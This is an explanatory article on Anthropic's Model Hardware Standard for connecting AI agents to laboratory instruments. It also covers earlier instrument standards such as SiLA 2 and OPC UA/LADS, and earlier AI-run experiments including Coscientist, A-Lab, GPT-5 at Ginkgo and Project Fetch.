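# The Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's interface between AI agents and laboratory equipment

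## Laboratory instruments, AI agents and the work of connecting them

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification for describing physical devices to AI agents and letting the agents operate them within set limits. It works with any company's AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, opened a research preview of MHS on 27 August 2026. A first group of scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers received an early version, others can apply, and Anthropic plans to release the standard as open source later. The work began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia that belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) described MHS as the company's first step into using AI to run machines.

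### One measurement, several machines

Biologists often need to measure how much protein a liquid contains. A standard method is the bicinchoninic acid (BCA) assay, in which a reagent turns purple in proportion to the protein present. The purple compound absorbs light at 562 nanometres, so an instrument can measure the strength of the colour by measuring absorption at that wavelength.

An automated version needs at least three machines. A liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between tubes or wells, dispenses the samples into a microplate, a flat plastic plate whose wells serve as tiny test tubes. A plate commonly has 96 wells, each holding a fifth of a millilitre or less. The liquid handler also fills some wells with known concentrations of a reference protein, bovine serum albumin, and adds the reagent. A robotic arm then carries the plate to a plate reader, which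 takes an optical measurement from every well.

The wells with known contents give a standard curve. If the wells at 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams of protein per millilitre show absorbances of 0.4 and 0.8, a sample that shows 0.6 contains about 0.75 milligrams per millilitre. A person can do the assay by hand with a pipette. Opentrons, a maker of liquid handlers that published its own protocol for the assay, says automation shortens bench time and reduces human error. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech chose this assay for one of the early trials of MHS.

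A research microscope is several devices in one frame. A motorised stage moves the sample, a focus drive changes the depth, a lamp or laser supplies the light and a camera records the image. These parts often come from different makers. Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, said that scientists had to build a custom software integration even to make a camera and a stage work together (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*). According to Anthropic, another microscopy set-up at Janelia ran on seven vendor programs with no shared interface.

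### Why instruments from different makers rarely work together

Most modern instruments come with a program that a person operates by clicking. Some also come with a programming interface, a set of commands that other software can use to operate the machine without a person. A driver translates between the software and the electronics. For example, a program might issue the command "set temperature to 37 degrees". The driver converts this into the bytes that the heater's circuits accept, and converts the bytes that come back into a number the program can use.

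Two makers can choose different commands for the same kind of instrument. One heater might take degrees Celsius and reply only once it reaches the target, while another takes tenths of a degree and replies at once. A program that runs the first heater will fail on the second. Instruments can also differ in the programming language they use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) gives the example of one machine that supports only Python code and another that uses Java. Physical connections vary too, partly because laboratories keep instruments for decades. *UniLabOS* (2025), which presents a software system for automated laboratories, lists the old RS-232 and GPIB connections alongside USB, Ethernet and makers' private protocols. Instruments also produce results in incompatible file formats, and details such as an instrument's calibration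 are often recorded only in someone's notes, or not at all.

Instrument makers have standardised the physical side of their equipment well. Microplates have an agreed footprint of 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres, so a liquid handler from one company can pass a plate to a reader from another. But as Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP*, a proposal for a protocol between agents and instruments, the agreement covers only geometry. It gives the liquid handler no way to send the reader data on which sample is in which well. Digital standards do exist, the best known being SiLA 2. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* credits SiLA 2 with reducing custom code, but notes that many instruments still lack a mature machine-readable description.

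Some instruments offer no usable programming interface. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* describes this problem in a self-driving laboratory, which couples automated equipment to an algorithm that picks the next experiment. The team needed a device to measure the size and surface charge of tiny particles. They could choose their other equipment with software control in mind, but no device on the market both met their measurement needs and gave outside software full control. They therefore wrote a program that imitates a person's key presses and mouse clicks in the manufacturer's application. This works with almost any instrument, but they acknowledge that it is not very robust, since an unexpected notification on the screen can disrupt the whole sequence.

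Anthropic's staff put part of the blame on manufacturers' closed systems. Jonah Cool, the company's head of science partnerships, told Forlini that scientific equipment suffers from brittle proprietary solutions, and that Anthropic wants to keep scientists from being locked in to one vendor. Cool has a product to promote, but people with no stake in MHS describe much the same situation. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), found that most instruments still ship without a standard control interface and that adding drivers later takes a lot of labour. This affects small laboratories most. The automation they can buy usually stands alone and handles a single step, according to *A mobile robot bridging manual and automated bioscientific workflows*, and their staff often have to install and troubleshoot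 it themselves. Because the machines aren't connected, someone has to carry plates from one to the next.

### How the number of connections grows

If each pair of connected devices needs its own translator, the number of translators can grow much faster than the number of devices. Each of n devices can pair with n − 1 others, and each pair shares one translator, so the total is at most n(n − 1)/2. With a common interface, each device needs only a connection to the interface, so the total is n.

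| Devices | Translators, if every pair needs one | Connections to a common interface |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 |
| 28 | 378 | 28 |

Adding an eighth device to a laboratory could require seven new translators, whereas with MHS each device connects only once. Bast made the same point to explain why complicated experiments took weeks to set up.

The formula gives the maximum number of connections, though, and the arithmetic alone predicts no saving for a small set-up such as the BCA assay, where three devices need three connections either way. Large laboratories seldom come near the maximum because they connect each device to one central program instead of connecting every pair. The control software at A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, runs 28 devices of 16 types, and according to Zhu and colleagues, the laboratory's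 engineers wrote the adapters by hand. That is a few dozen pieces of code at most, compared with 378 if every pair were connected. The laboratory was still productive with custom code, and Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2024) reported around 3,500 samples in a year and a half in *AlabOS*.

Other laboratories could not easily reuse A-Lab's work, because a driver written for one central program seldom fits another. A second team with the same furnace has to start again. Each pairing of a control program and an instrument needs its own adapter, so ten AI systems that each run the same 28 kinds of instrument require 280 adapters. If they all use one shared protocol, each system and each kind of instrument needs to support it only once, for a total of 38 implementations. Zhu and colleagues base their case for a common protocol on this reduction from n × m to n + m, where n is the number of systems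 and m the number of kinds of instrument. Nobody had yet implemented the design they proposed, but the arithmetic holds for any shared standard, including MHS.

The standard saves work only if people use it. Someone still has to write a driver for each kind of instrument, and other laboratories save work by downloading that driver instead of writing their own. If few drivers are available, the standard will save little work even if it is well designed.

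### Agents, harnesses and scripts

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To operate equipment, such as a motor, it needs a harness, which is software that passes it information and carries out the actions it chooses. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in this way, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing again.

For example, to keep a plate at 37 degrees, the harness gives the model that goal, a list of available commands and the latest reading, say 31 degrees. The model produces a command to raise the heater's setting. The harness sends the command to the heater's driver, waits, takes a new reading and gives it to the model. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is done or a person stops it. If several instruments are connected, the same loop can cover a whole experiment. The agent can start the plate reader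 once the liquid handler has finished, and change a setting when the readings look wrong.

Earlier laboratory automation mostly runs on deterministic scripts, which follow fixed rules with no language model making decisions. The heating task that Fei and colleagues describe at A-Lab is typical. The script always reserves a furnace and then a robotic arm, has the arm load the samples, releases the arm for other jobs while the furnace heats to the temperature an operator has set, then reserves the arm again to unload the samples. If the arm has an error it cannot recover from, the software notifies a human operator and waits.

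The advantage of having an agent decide each step is that it can respond to events no programmer foresaw. But each decision takes time, and some hardware has to react faster than the model can. Each decision also costs money, because the model must process all the text it receives. The model may also choose badly, or choose differently on two runs of the same experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's false sentence, which is undesirable, with a wrong command in a laboratory, which can damage equipment, waste scarce material or put someone in danger.

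Having an agent write the script combines some of the benefits of model reasoning and fixed scripts. In a test reported by Anthropic, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and used a camera to measure how far the beam had moved, until it had worked out how the adjustments behaved. It then wrote a deterministic script that aligned the laser as a single command, with no further reasoning by the model. SiliconANGLE noted that such scripts cost less to run than having a model configure the device each time. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a similar, growing practice among agents that work only with software. These agents write code that calls their tools, because passing every intermediate result back through the model becomes expensive and error-prone once there are dozens of tools. They consider a model's probabilistic reasoning useful for exploration but a liability when it has to commit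 to a course of action.

A scientist can also read a script before it runs, which isn't possible with decisions an agent has yet to make. But the script keeps any mistakes the agent made. If Claude had misjudged how the laser responds, the script would quickly repeat the error and would not detect it unless it included a check on the result.

### The claim about integration time

Anthropic says that laboratories and factories typically need "weeks, if not months" to set up and integrate their hardware, and that MHS cuts the integration work to "hours or minutes". The first claim is believable because it agrees with Bast's experience at Janelia and with complaints in the research literature. The second is Anthropic's own summary of its early projects, given without the number of devices or a definition of a finished integration. Getting a plate reader to respond to a command is a much smaller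 job than getting a three-machine assay to produce protein concentrations that a scientist would trust.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because a laboratory that adopts MHS has both a common interface and an AI agent helping with the set-up. Bast said that the agent speeds up that stage. Language models can already write control code for instruments without a new standard, and *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a remedy for laboratories that depend on commercial equipment with proprietary software. Some of the saving that Anthropic attributes to MHS may therefore come from the model's programming ability. A fair test would be to time the same agent setting up the same instruments twice, once with MHS and once with only the makers' manuals and interfaces.

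The claim also leaves out equipment that has no programming interface, such as the particle analyser that the nanomaterials group had to operate through simulated mouse clicks. Alek Kemeny, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told Forlini that the company is working with manufacturers to add interfaces to new products. That does little for laboratories that rely on older equipment, such as an expensive ten-year-old microscope. For equipment that does have an interface, the first evidence on how much time MHS saves comes from the few laboratories and manufacturers that had it before the preview opened.

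## Standards for laboratory instruments before AI agents

Work on a common interface for laboratory instruments began long before MHS. SiLA (Standardization in Lab Automation), a non-profit consortium, released its first standards in 2009 and has since replaced them with SiLA 2. OPC UA, a standard for communication between factory machines, gained a laboratory version in 2024. Other developers wrote shared driver libraries without waiting for instrument makers to agree on a standard. These efforts have reduced custom code in some laboratories, but none has become universal.

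### SiLA 2

SiLA 2 groups an instrument's functions into features. *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* gives the example of a magnetic stirrer that can also heat. The stirrer would have one feature for heating, one for stirring, and a standard one, required on every SiLA 2 instrument, that other software can use to look up the others.

A feature contains commands, which make the instrument act, and properties, which software can read once or subscribe to. The heating feature might have a command called "set temperature" and a property called "current temperature". Whoever writes the feature defines both in an XML file, a text format that people and programs can read, and gives every parameter a type. *SiLA 2 hands on bringing automation to the laboratory* (2019) describes an automated freezer whose "Get tube" command takes a list of tube IDs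 as text and returns the tubes' positions on the output rack.

Suppose a laboratory connects the stirrer to its network. A small program called a SiLA server, running on the stirrer or on a computer attached to it, broadcasts its address so that the laboratory's control software can find it without anyone entering the address. The control software uses the standard feature to retrieve the other features and their definitions. It can then call "set temperature" with the value 60 and subscribe to the current temperature to see when the liquid reaches that temperature. The messages travel over gRPC, a general system for calling functions on another computer, so the control software and the server can use different programming languages.

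The SiLA consortium left the content of features largely open, and it listed "no mandatory commands" among the improvements when it presented its plans for SiLA 2. One maker's heater can therefore have a "set temperature" command while another's has "start heating" with a target temperature and a heating rate, and both comply with the standard. The consortium publishes common features to limit such differences, and *SiLA 2 going fancy with features* (2020) advises people who write features to keep their definitions as independent of the vendor as possible. Where commands still differ, other software can at least read both definitions.

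SiLA 2 also covers only individual instruments. Coordinating several in one experiment requires separate software, such as the open-source SiLA 2 Manager.

### OPC UA and LADS

An OPC UA server presents a machine as linked nodes, some of which are variables that other software can read or write and some of which are methods it can call. Every object of a given type has the same named parts, so software that can find the set-point on one temperature controller can find it on another maker's. Industry groups define the types for their fields in companion specifications. The one for laboratories is the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS), which came out in January 2024, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a commentary on MHS.

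According to the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*, LADS describes each instrument through a hardware view and a functional view. For the heated stirrer, the hardware view would list the heating plate and the motor, with identifying details and maintenance records, and the stirrer's calibration status. The functional view would list a temperature sensor, a temperature controller and a speed controller. To heat the liquid, the control software writes 60 to the temperature controller's set-point and starts the controller. The OPC Foundation also expects software to be able to change alarm limits and calibration values remotely.

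Many instruments also store programs, such as "heat for 20 minutes, then cool". Under LADS, the control software can start a stored program, track its current step and collect a result that records who started the run and which samples it used. An instrument that does two jobs at once can appear as two virtual devices. For example, a bioreactor with two vessels can have a separate set of functions and program for each vessel.

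LADS specifies more of an instrument's structure than SiLA 2 does, which should make it easier to swap one maker's controller for another's, but it also gives makers more to implement. Zhu and colleagues call the underlying OPC UA architecture heavyweight.

### Libraries of drivers

PyLabRobot, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2023, is an open-source Python library for controlling liquid handlers. Its first version supported machines from Hamilton, Tecan and Opentrons. A scientist writes a script with general commands, such as picking up a tip, drawing 100 microlitres from one well and dispensing it into another. Separate code for each make of robot, called a backend, translates these commands into the robot's own instructions, so the instruments do not need to share a standard. The library also records where each plate and tip rack sits on the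 robot's deck.

To move the script to another robot, the scientist changes the backend and the deck layout. The main attraction of this approach is that the robot's maker doesn't have to cooperate. But volunteers have to write each backend and repair it when the maker changes the robot's firmware. A common command also can't give a robot abilities it lacks, so a script that uses eight independently moving pipettes won't run on a robot with two.

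UniteLabs, a laboratory software company, sells access to a collection of drivers that it calls connectors. Its documentation page *SiLA* explains that every connector uses SiLA 2's structure of features, commands and properties, whatever the instrument's own interface. To add an instrument, a developer writes ordinary Python functions, and the company's tools generate the SiLA 2 code. Customers get a common interface even for instruments whose makers have never adopted SiLA 2, but they depend on UniteLabs for it.

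### Why none became universal

Nobody has published a count of how many instruments use each standard. SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, collects ratings from people who work with the standards. They give SiLA 4 for adoption, 3 for vendor support and 5 for activity. Because these people already use SiLA, their ratings are weak evidence about laboratories that don't. The software is still maintained. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of MHS by the software company noze, found updates to the C# and Python versions of SiLA 2 in August 2026.

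Support from instrument makers came slowly. When *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* appeared in the early 2020s, very few devices had a built-in SiLA 2 server, and the laboratory it describes had to run translation programs for the rest. *Control of parallelized bioreactors I* describes the same approach for 48 small bioreactors that used an old serial connection. Both laboratories got a standard interface, but only by writing custom drivers, which a standard should make unnecessary.

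The best evidence on manufacturers' plans comes from Berger's master's thesis, *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, which the drug company Roche supervised jointly with FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences. Roche wanted to know which standard to choose for a laboratory building that it plans to open in 2029. Berger surveyed makers of benchtop instruments at a 2024 trade fair and found growing support for SiLA 2, with LADS less established. Laboratory equipment integrators and representatives of the standards bodies told Berger that user demand strongly influences what manufacturers adopt. Adoption therefore starts slowly, because laboratories have little reason to ask for a standard that few instruments support. Berger recommended that Roche include SiLA 2 in its requests for proposals. Small buyers, such as a university group that buys one plate reader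 every ten years, lack Roche's power to influence suppliers this way.

The savings also take time to appear. ZEISS's *R&D lab automation at scale* rates the initial effort of integration as about the same with standards as with proprietary interfaces. The advantage of standards appears when a laboratory changes its workflow or adds devices. For a single laboratory with a fixed workflow, ZEISS considers standardisation optional in the short term, even though the company belongs to the SiLA consortium, has a role on its board and sells integration services.

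*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* identifies drift between versions of a standard as a long-term maintenance problem. SiLA 2, for example, added connections to cloud services only in version 1.1, so UniteLabs supplies a gateway for instruments whose servers use the older version.

Large physics facilities have come much closer to a single system. Zhu and colleagues report that 26 of the 28 beamlines at the NSLS-II synchrotron, an X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory, use the same pair of open-source programs, Bluesky and Ophyd, to control equipment and run experiments. Several other synchrotrons have adopted them. One organisation runs all the beamlines at such a facility and can employ engineers to write the drivers, whereas most biology laboratories buy finished instruments from many companies and don't have such engineers.

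### A language model writes the translation

Berger also ran a pilot to test how much work SiLA 2 takes in practice. It automated the preparation of a buffer, a solution that holds its acidity steady, with a balance, a pH meter and a small robotic arm. None of the three had a SiLA 2 server, so Berger wrote servers that converted each instrument's own commands to the standard format. All the devices worked together in a simulated workflow. Berger tried the servers on Windows and Linux, and tried the balance server on two other models. For comparison, Berger wrote a basic OPC UA server for the balance, because there was no LADS reference code in Python. It integrated the balance about as well as the SiLA 2 server did.

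Many laboratory balances respond to short text codes. On a typical Mettler Toledo model, S requests a stable weight and T resets the scale to zero with a container on it. Someone has to turn each code into a named command with typed parameters and a list of possible errors. Much of this work is reading a manual and rewriting its contents in another format, which is a natural task for a language model.

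Berger gave this job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The method loaded the balance's command manual and the SiLA 2 specification, extracted the commands, parameters and error messages, and checked the resulting feature files against a template. Berger called the results promising but found that the method still needed manual oversight and better documentation. The published summary gives no error rate, so it shows only that a general-purpose model could already do part of the integration work in 2024 with a person checking it. Stronger models will probably need better documentation too, since they cannot look up a command that the manual leaves out.

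### Do agents need something more?

In June 2026 Zhu and colleagues argued for their own Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), partly on the grounds that the existing standards do not suit AI agents. All five authors work at Shiyanjia Lab, a Chinese company that analyses samples for researchers. Such a company could benefit from LAP's planned directory, through which agents would find and use instruments in other laboratories.

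Zhu and colleagues argue that the older standards were designed for fixed scripts, while agents may try something that nobody planned for. They conclude that an agent must be told explicitly what each instrument can physically do, which actions are dangerous and whether someone else is using the machine.

LAP would give each instrument a signed description. One example is for an X-ray diffractometer, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. The description limits the starting angle of a scan to between 5 and 120 degrees and the power to 2.2 kilowatts, and lists interlocks on the shutter and the door. Every capability has a hazard class from S0 to S3. Actions in the two highest classes need a person's signed approval for the exact task and settings, so an agent could not use approval for one laser power to run at a higher one. To use an instrument, an agent takes out a lease that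 expires unless the agent renews it.

Two older standards, SiLA 2 and OPC UA, have ways to reserve an instrument, but makers can leave them out, so an agent cannot count on them. SiLA 2 has an optional feature, LockController, that gives one client sole use of an instrument, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong to say that the standard has "no concept of exclusive resource reservation". In *FEATURE-LockingController* (2021), a developer requested the feature for the Python version of SiLA 2 because many devices can handle only one command at a time, and pointed to existing versions in C# and Java. Under the OPC Foundation's *Locking model*, an OPC UA server should reject other applications' attempts to change a locked device, and it releases the lock after a period of inactivity. This is very close to LAP's lease.

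Zhu and colleagues also describe SiLA 2's feature definitions as static, with no negotiation while the instrument is running. The definitions are static, but software doesn't have to know them in advance. CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on* generates controls for any SiLA device from the features that the device reports. A language model could read the same definitions and work out how to heat a beaker on an unfamiliar stirrer. A SiLA 2 feature also allows the limits on a parameter to change during operation, and *WIP*, a proposed change to a SiLA 2 tool, contains draft support for it. The criticism that LADS relies on templates and cannot compose new procedures fits its stored programs better than its individual functions, which software can start, stop and adjust in any order.

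The claim about physical limits is partly right. A SiLA 2 feature can give a parameter a unit, a minimum and a maximum, and OPC UA has equivalent fields for numerical values. A range of 20 to 300 degrees might protect a hotplate, but it wouldn't stop an agent from setting the hotplate to 300 degrees under a beaker of ethanol, which boils at 78. LAP deals with part of this problem by attaching notes to a sample, such as a warning that it reacts with air, for a coordinating program to check before the sample enters the next instrument. Laboratories with a single instrument can run LAP without the coordinator, but they would lose that check.

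Zhu and colleagues' strongest argument concerns hazard classes. Neither SiLA 2 nor LADS has a standard field that marks one command as more dangerous than another, or a way to tie a person's approval to particular settings. A manufacturer can put a warning in a command's description, but that works only if the agent heeds it. LAP's own labels would not be fully reliable either, because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a laboratory could give a hazardous operation a low class to avoid seeking approval. They propose a minimum class for each type of instrument, but this requires a list of instrument types that does not exist yet.

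Another proposal, the Science Context Protocol, is further along in practice. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released it in December 2025, and Zhu and colleagues report that it runs on a platform with more than 1,600 tools, though that figure includes tools other than laboratory instruments. The protocol sends all access through a central hub, which competitors at Shiyanjia Lab criticise as a single point of failure.

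Supporters of the older standards have not responded directly to LAP. ZEISS comes closest, arguing that "Standards do not compete with AI - they enable it", because AI systems need consistent, structured data. This is a fair defence of standards, but it doesn't address hazard classes or approvals. The SiLA consortium has started to work on AI, and *Standards to Power the Lab* lists an AI working group led by Tom Kissling of Roche.

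The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. LAP would run on top of SiLA 2 or OPC UA and translate an agent's requests into their commands. The consortium could also publish a new SiLA 2 feature for hazard classes, since the standard lets anyone define features. Instrument makers would have to adopt it, and their record with SiLA 2 suggests that this would take years. MHS also relies on a description that states the device's limits. This description is written for a model to read, and noze considers it the main difference between MHS and the older standards.

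The description of a limit also has to be separate from the mechanism that enforces it. The OPC UA specification for robotics includes a robot's safety state, such as whether an emergency stop is active. The OPC Foundation states that this is for information only, and not for use in functional safety applications as defined in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. An agent could read that someone had pressed the emergency stop, but the circuit that halts the arm has to work without OPC UA. For LAP, Zhu and colleagues likewise treat an instrument's report on its interlocks as advisory and rely on the physical interlocks as the last line of defence.

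## AI-run experiments and Anthropic's steps towards hardware, 2023 to mid-2026

Researchers connected language models to laboratory equipment before there was a standard for doing so. They built each connection for particular instruments and decided how much of the experiment to leave to the model.

### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) presented Coscientist, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. A user types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". A copy of GPT-4 called the Planner then picks one of four commands: search the web, run Python code, search an instrument's documentation, or carry out an experiment. It receives the result and picks the next command.

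Coscientist controlled its instruments through existing interfaces. It wrote Python scripts for an Opentrons OT-2 liquid handler and code in the language that customers of Emerald Cloud Lab, an automated laboratory operated remotely, use to order experiments. GPT-4 lacked information about this language and about the OT-2's heater-shaker module, which Opentrons had released after the model's training data ended. The team therefore gave Coscientist a search tool that found the passages in the documentation closest in meaning to the Planner's query.

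The six test tasks were planning the synthesis of known compounds, searching hardware documentation, running commands at the cloud laboratory, controlling the liquid handler, combining several instruments, and optimising reactions from existing data. In the most demanding physical test, Coscientist had to carry out two reactions that join carbon atoms, using a plate of stock solutions. It looked up the reactions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a script for the OT-2. Coscientist initially got the name of a heater-shaker command wrong, but corrected it after consulting the documentation, and the script then ran. Chemical analysis showed that both intended products had formed, though not that the yields were good.

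People still moved the plates by hand in this test, but Boiko and colleagues report that no human made any of the decisions. Coscientist needed more help with a simpler problem, finding which three wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It asked for measurements from a plate reader, but solved the problem only after a prompt told it to think about how colours absorb light. At Emerald Cloud Lab its code ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample, which can spoil the measurement.

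The optimisation task used two published datasets instead of new laboratory work. For up to 20 rounds, Coscientist chose reaction conditions from the data and received the yield that other chemists had recorded. It found good conditions faster than a standard optimisation algorithm. Boiko and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the data in training, but they argued that its first guesses would then have been better. ChemCrow, another GPT-4 system of the same period, had 18 chemistry tools. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* that it planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

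### A-Lab and its disputed materials

A-Lab, the materials laboratory at Berkeley with hand-written adapters for its devices, published its first results three weeks before Coscientist's appeared. It was more automated than Coscientist but relied less on language models, and no general-purpose chat model ran it. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) selected compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and used the system to try to make them.

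For each compound, a model trained on recipes from more than 24,000 publications suggested up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar materials. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. If the target made up half the product or less, another algorithm used the observed reactions to choose better ingredients. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in 17 days and, by the current count, made 36 of its 57 targets. The recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36.

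People or software could submit jobs to all the stations through one programming interface. Early on, the team had to rig up a fake finger so that the robots could start one of the machines, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Staff loaded the powders and containers, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with equipment errors, which occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half.

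The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, and human intervention raised the total to 43. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They praised the robotics and the choice of recipes, but attributed the errors to how the products were identified.

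X-ray diffraction gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. Software identifies the material by fitting the patterns of candidate compounds to the measured one. The compounds on A-Lab's list came from calculations that give each element its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. Such a disordered crystal may be a known material even if the ordered version would be new, and diffraction cannot always distinguish the two. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

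In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected their A-Lab paper in *Author Correction* (2026). They reduced the total from 41 compounds to 36, removing one that had been in the training data by mistake and classing four more as inconclusive after reanalysing the patterns by hand. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

In the correction, the team concedes the main point about novelty. The remaining 36 are not all discoveries either, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. They are still evidence that the laboratory could make a requested material, often with substantial impurities, from a recipe its software had chosen.

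This dispute also shows the limits of a better instrument interface. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between carrying out the intended experiment and having a record that supports the scientific claim. A standard such as MHS mainly helps with carrying out the experiment. It could make the diffraction data easier to retrieve, but A-Lab already had the data and needed better analysis, and probably a second kind of measurement for the ambiguous cases.

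### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, announced a much larger experiment with a general-purpose model. GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. The aim was to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein's glow made the results easy to measure.

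GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's systems, and the instruments were at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. Each instrument sits on a cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between carts. Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the model produced a file listing the contents of each well on a 384-well plate and never wrote instructions for the instruments. A validation program checked the layout, the controls, the available reagents and the volumes. Ginkgo's software then turned the valid files into runs of protocols that the company's staff had written. A plate held 78 different mixtures, each in four wells, plus controls. The measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next design.

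Under this arrangement, GPT-5 did not have to solve most of the integration problem that MHS addresses. Ginkgo had already solved it for its own carts, and Smith and colleagues wanted to use the model for biology instead of debugging protocols. The drawback is that GPT-5 could vary only what the file allowed, such as the amount of salt, and could not decide to shake the plate.

After six rounds over six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published mixture. These prices cover the ingredients. People obtained both figures in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen and makes much more protein than in the plates the robots used.

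| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Grams per litre in tubes | Grams per litre in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest new mixture | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| New mixture that did better in plates | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |

The cheapest new mixture would cost about $4,400 per gram of protein in a 384-well plate, since the same ingredients yield roughly a tenth as much there. The mixture in the last row is probably more useful to an automated laboratory, although its yield in plates varied widely between repeats.

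People also contributed to the improvement. After GPT-5 recorded large differences between identical wells in its notes, Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. They bought reagents the model had suggested, and improved the DNA and cell extract. They also prepared and loaded the materials and did the tube tests by hand.

The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round. By then GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best mixture, and the DNA and cell extract had improved. Nobody tested these changes separately, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 40% came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautioned against giving AI all the credit.

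Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. On the other, GPT-5 had tried to fit in more reagents than the volume allowed. This appears to be the case Joy Jiao of OpenAI described in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, in which the model specified a negative amount of water. The error rate was low partly because the validation program had already rejected other flawed designs. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed to allow for these rejections.

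OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while the preprint lists 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates for the six rounds. Both figures far exceed what Coscientist attempted. But the result may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, a standard gel test detected only six.

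Getting a model to write the robot's instructions was still difficult in 2026. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's request into instructions for a single automated workstation. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that the system's final version could load valid instructions every time for four of five test experiments, but the physical robot fully executed only two of the five. An expert working with AutoLabs improved the results but missed some errors, including omitted stirring speeds. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it proceeded alone.

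### Project Fetch

Anthropic's early hardware research involved robots instead of laboratory instruments. The company had found that Claude could not yet train a control program for a simulated four-legged robot without human help. For *Project Fetch*, published in November 2025, it used a real robot and put people in charge. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude.

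Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers and write a program to steer the robot. In the last phase, the robot had to find and fetch the ball on its own. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its robot could eventually find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

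Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method because of a false claim, and succeeded only after the organisers gave it a hint. It then needed most of the day to get usable data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Anthropic concluded that connecting to hardware and understanding it, the step MHS targets, was surprisingly difficult for both people and AI.

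Claude's help had some drawbacks. The team that used it wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, and some of this was a distraction. The team without Claude was quicker to write a steering program and to track the robot's position, although its steering program relied on occasional still pictures instead of live video. The team with Claude also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, which was a valid command, but nobody had checked that there was enough space. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

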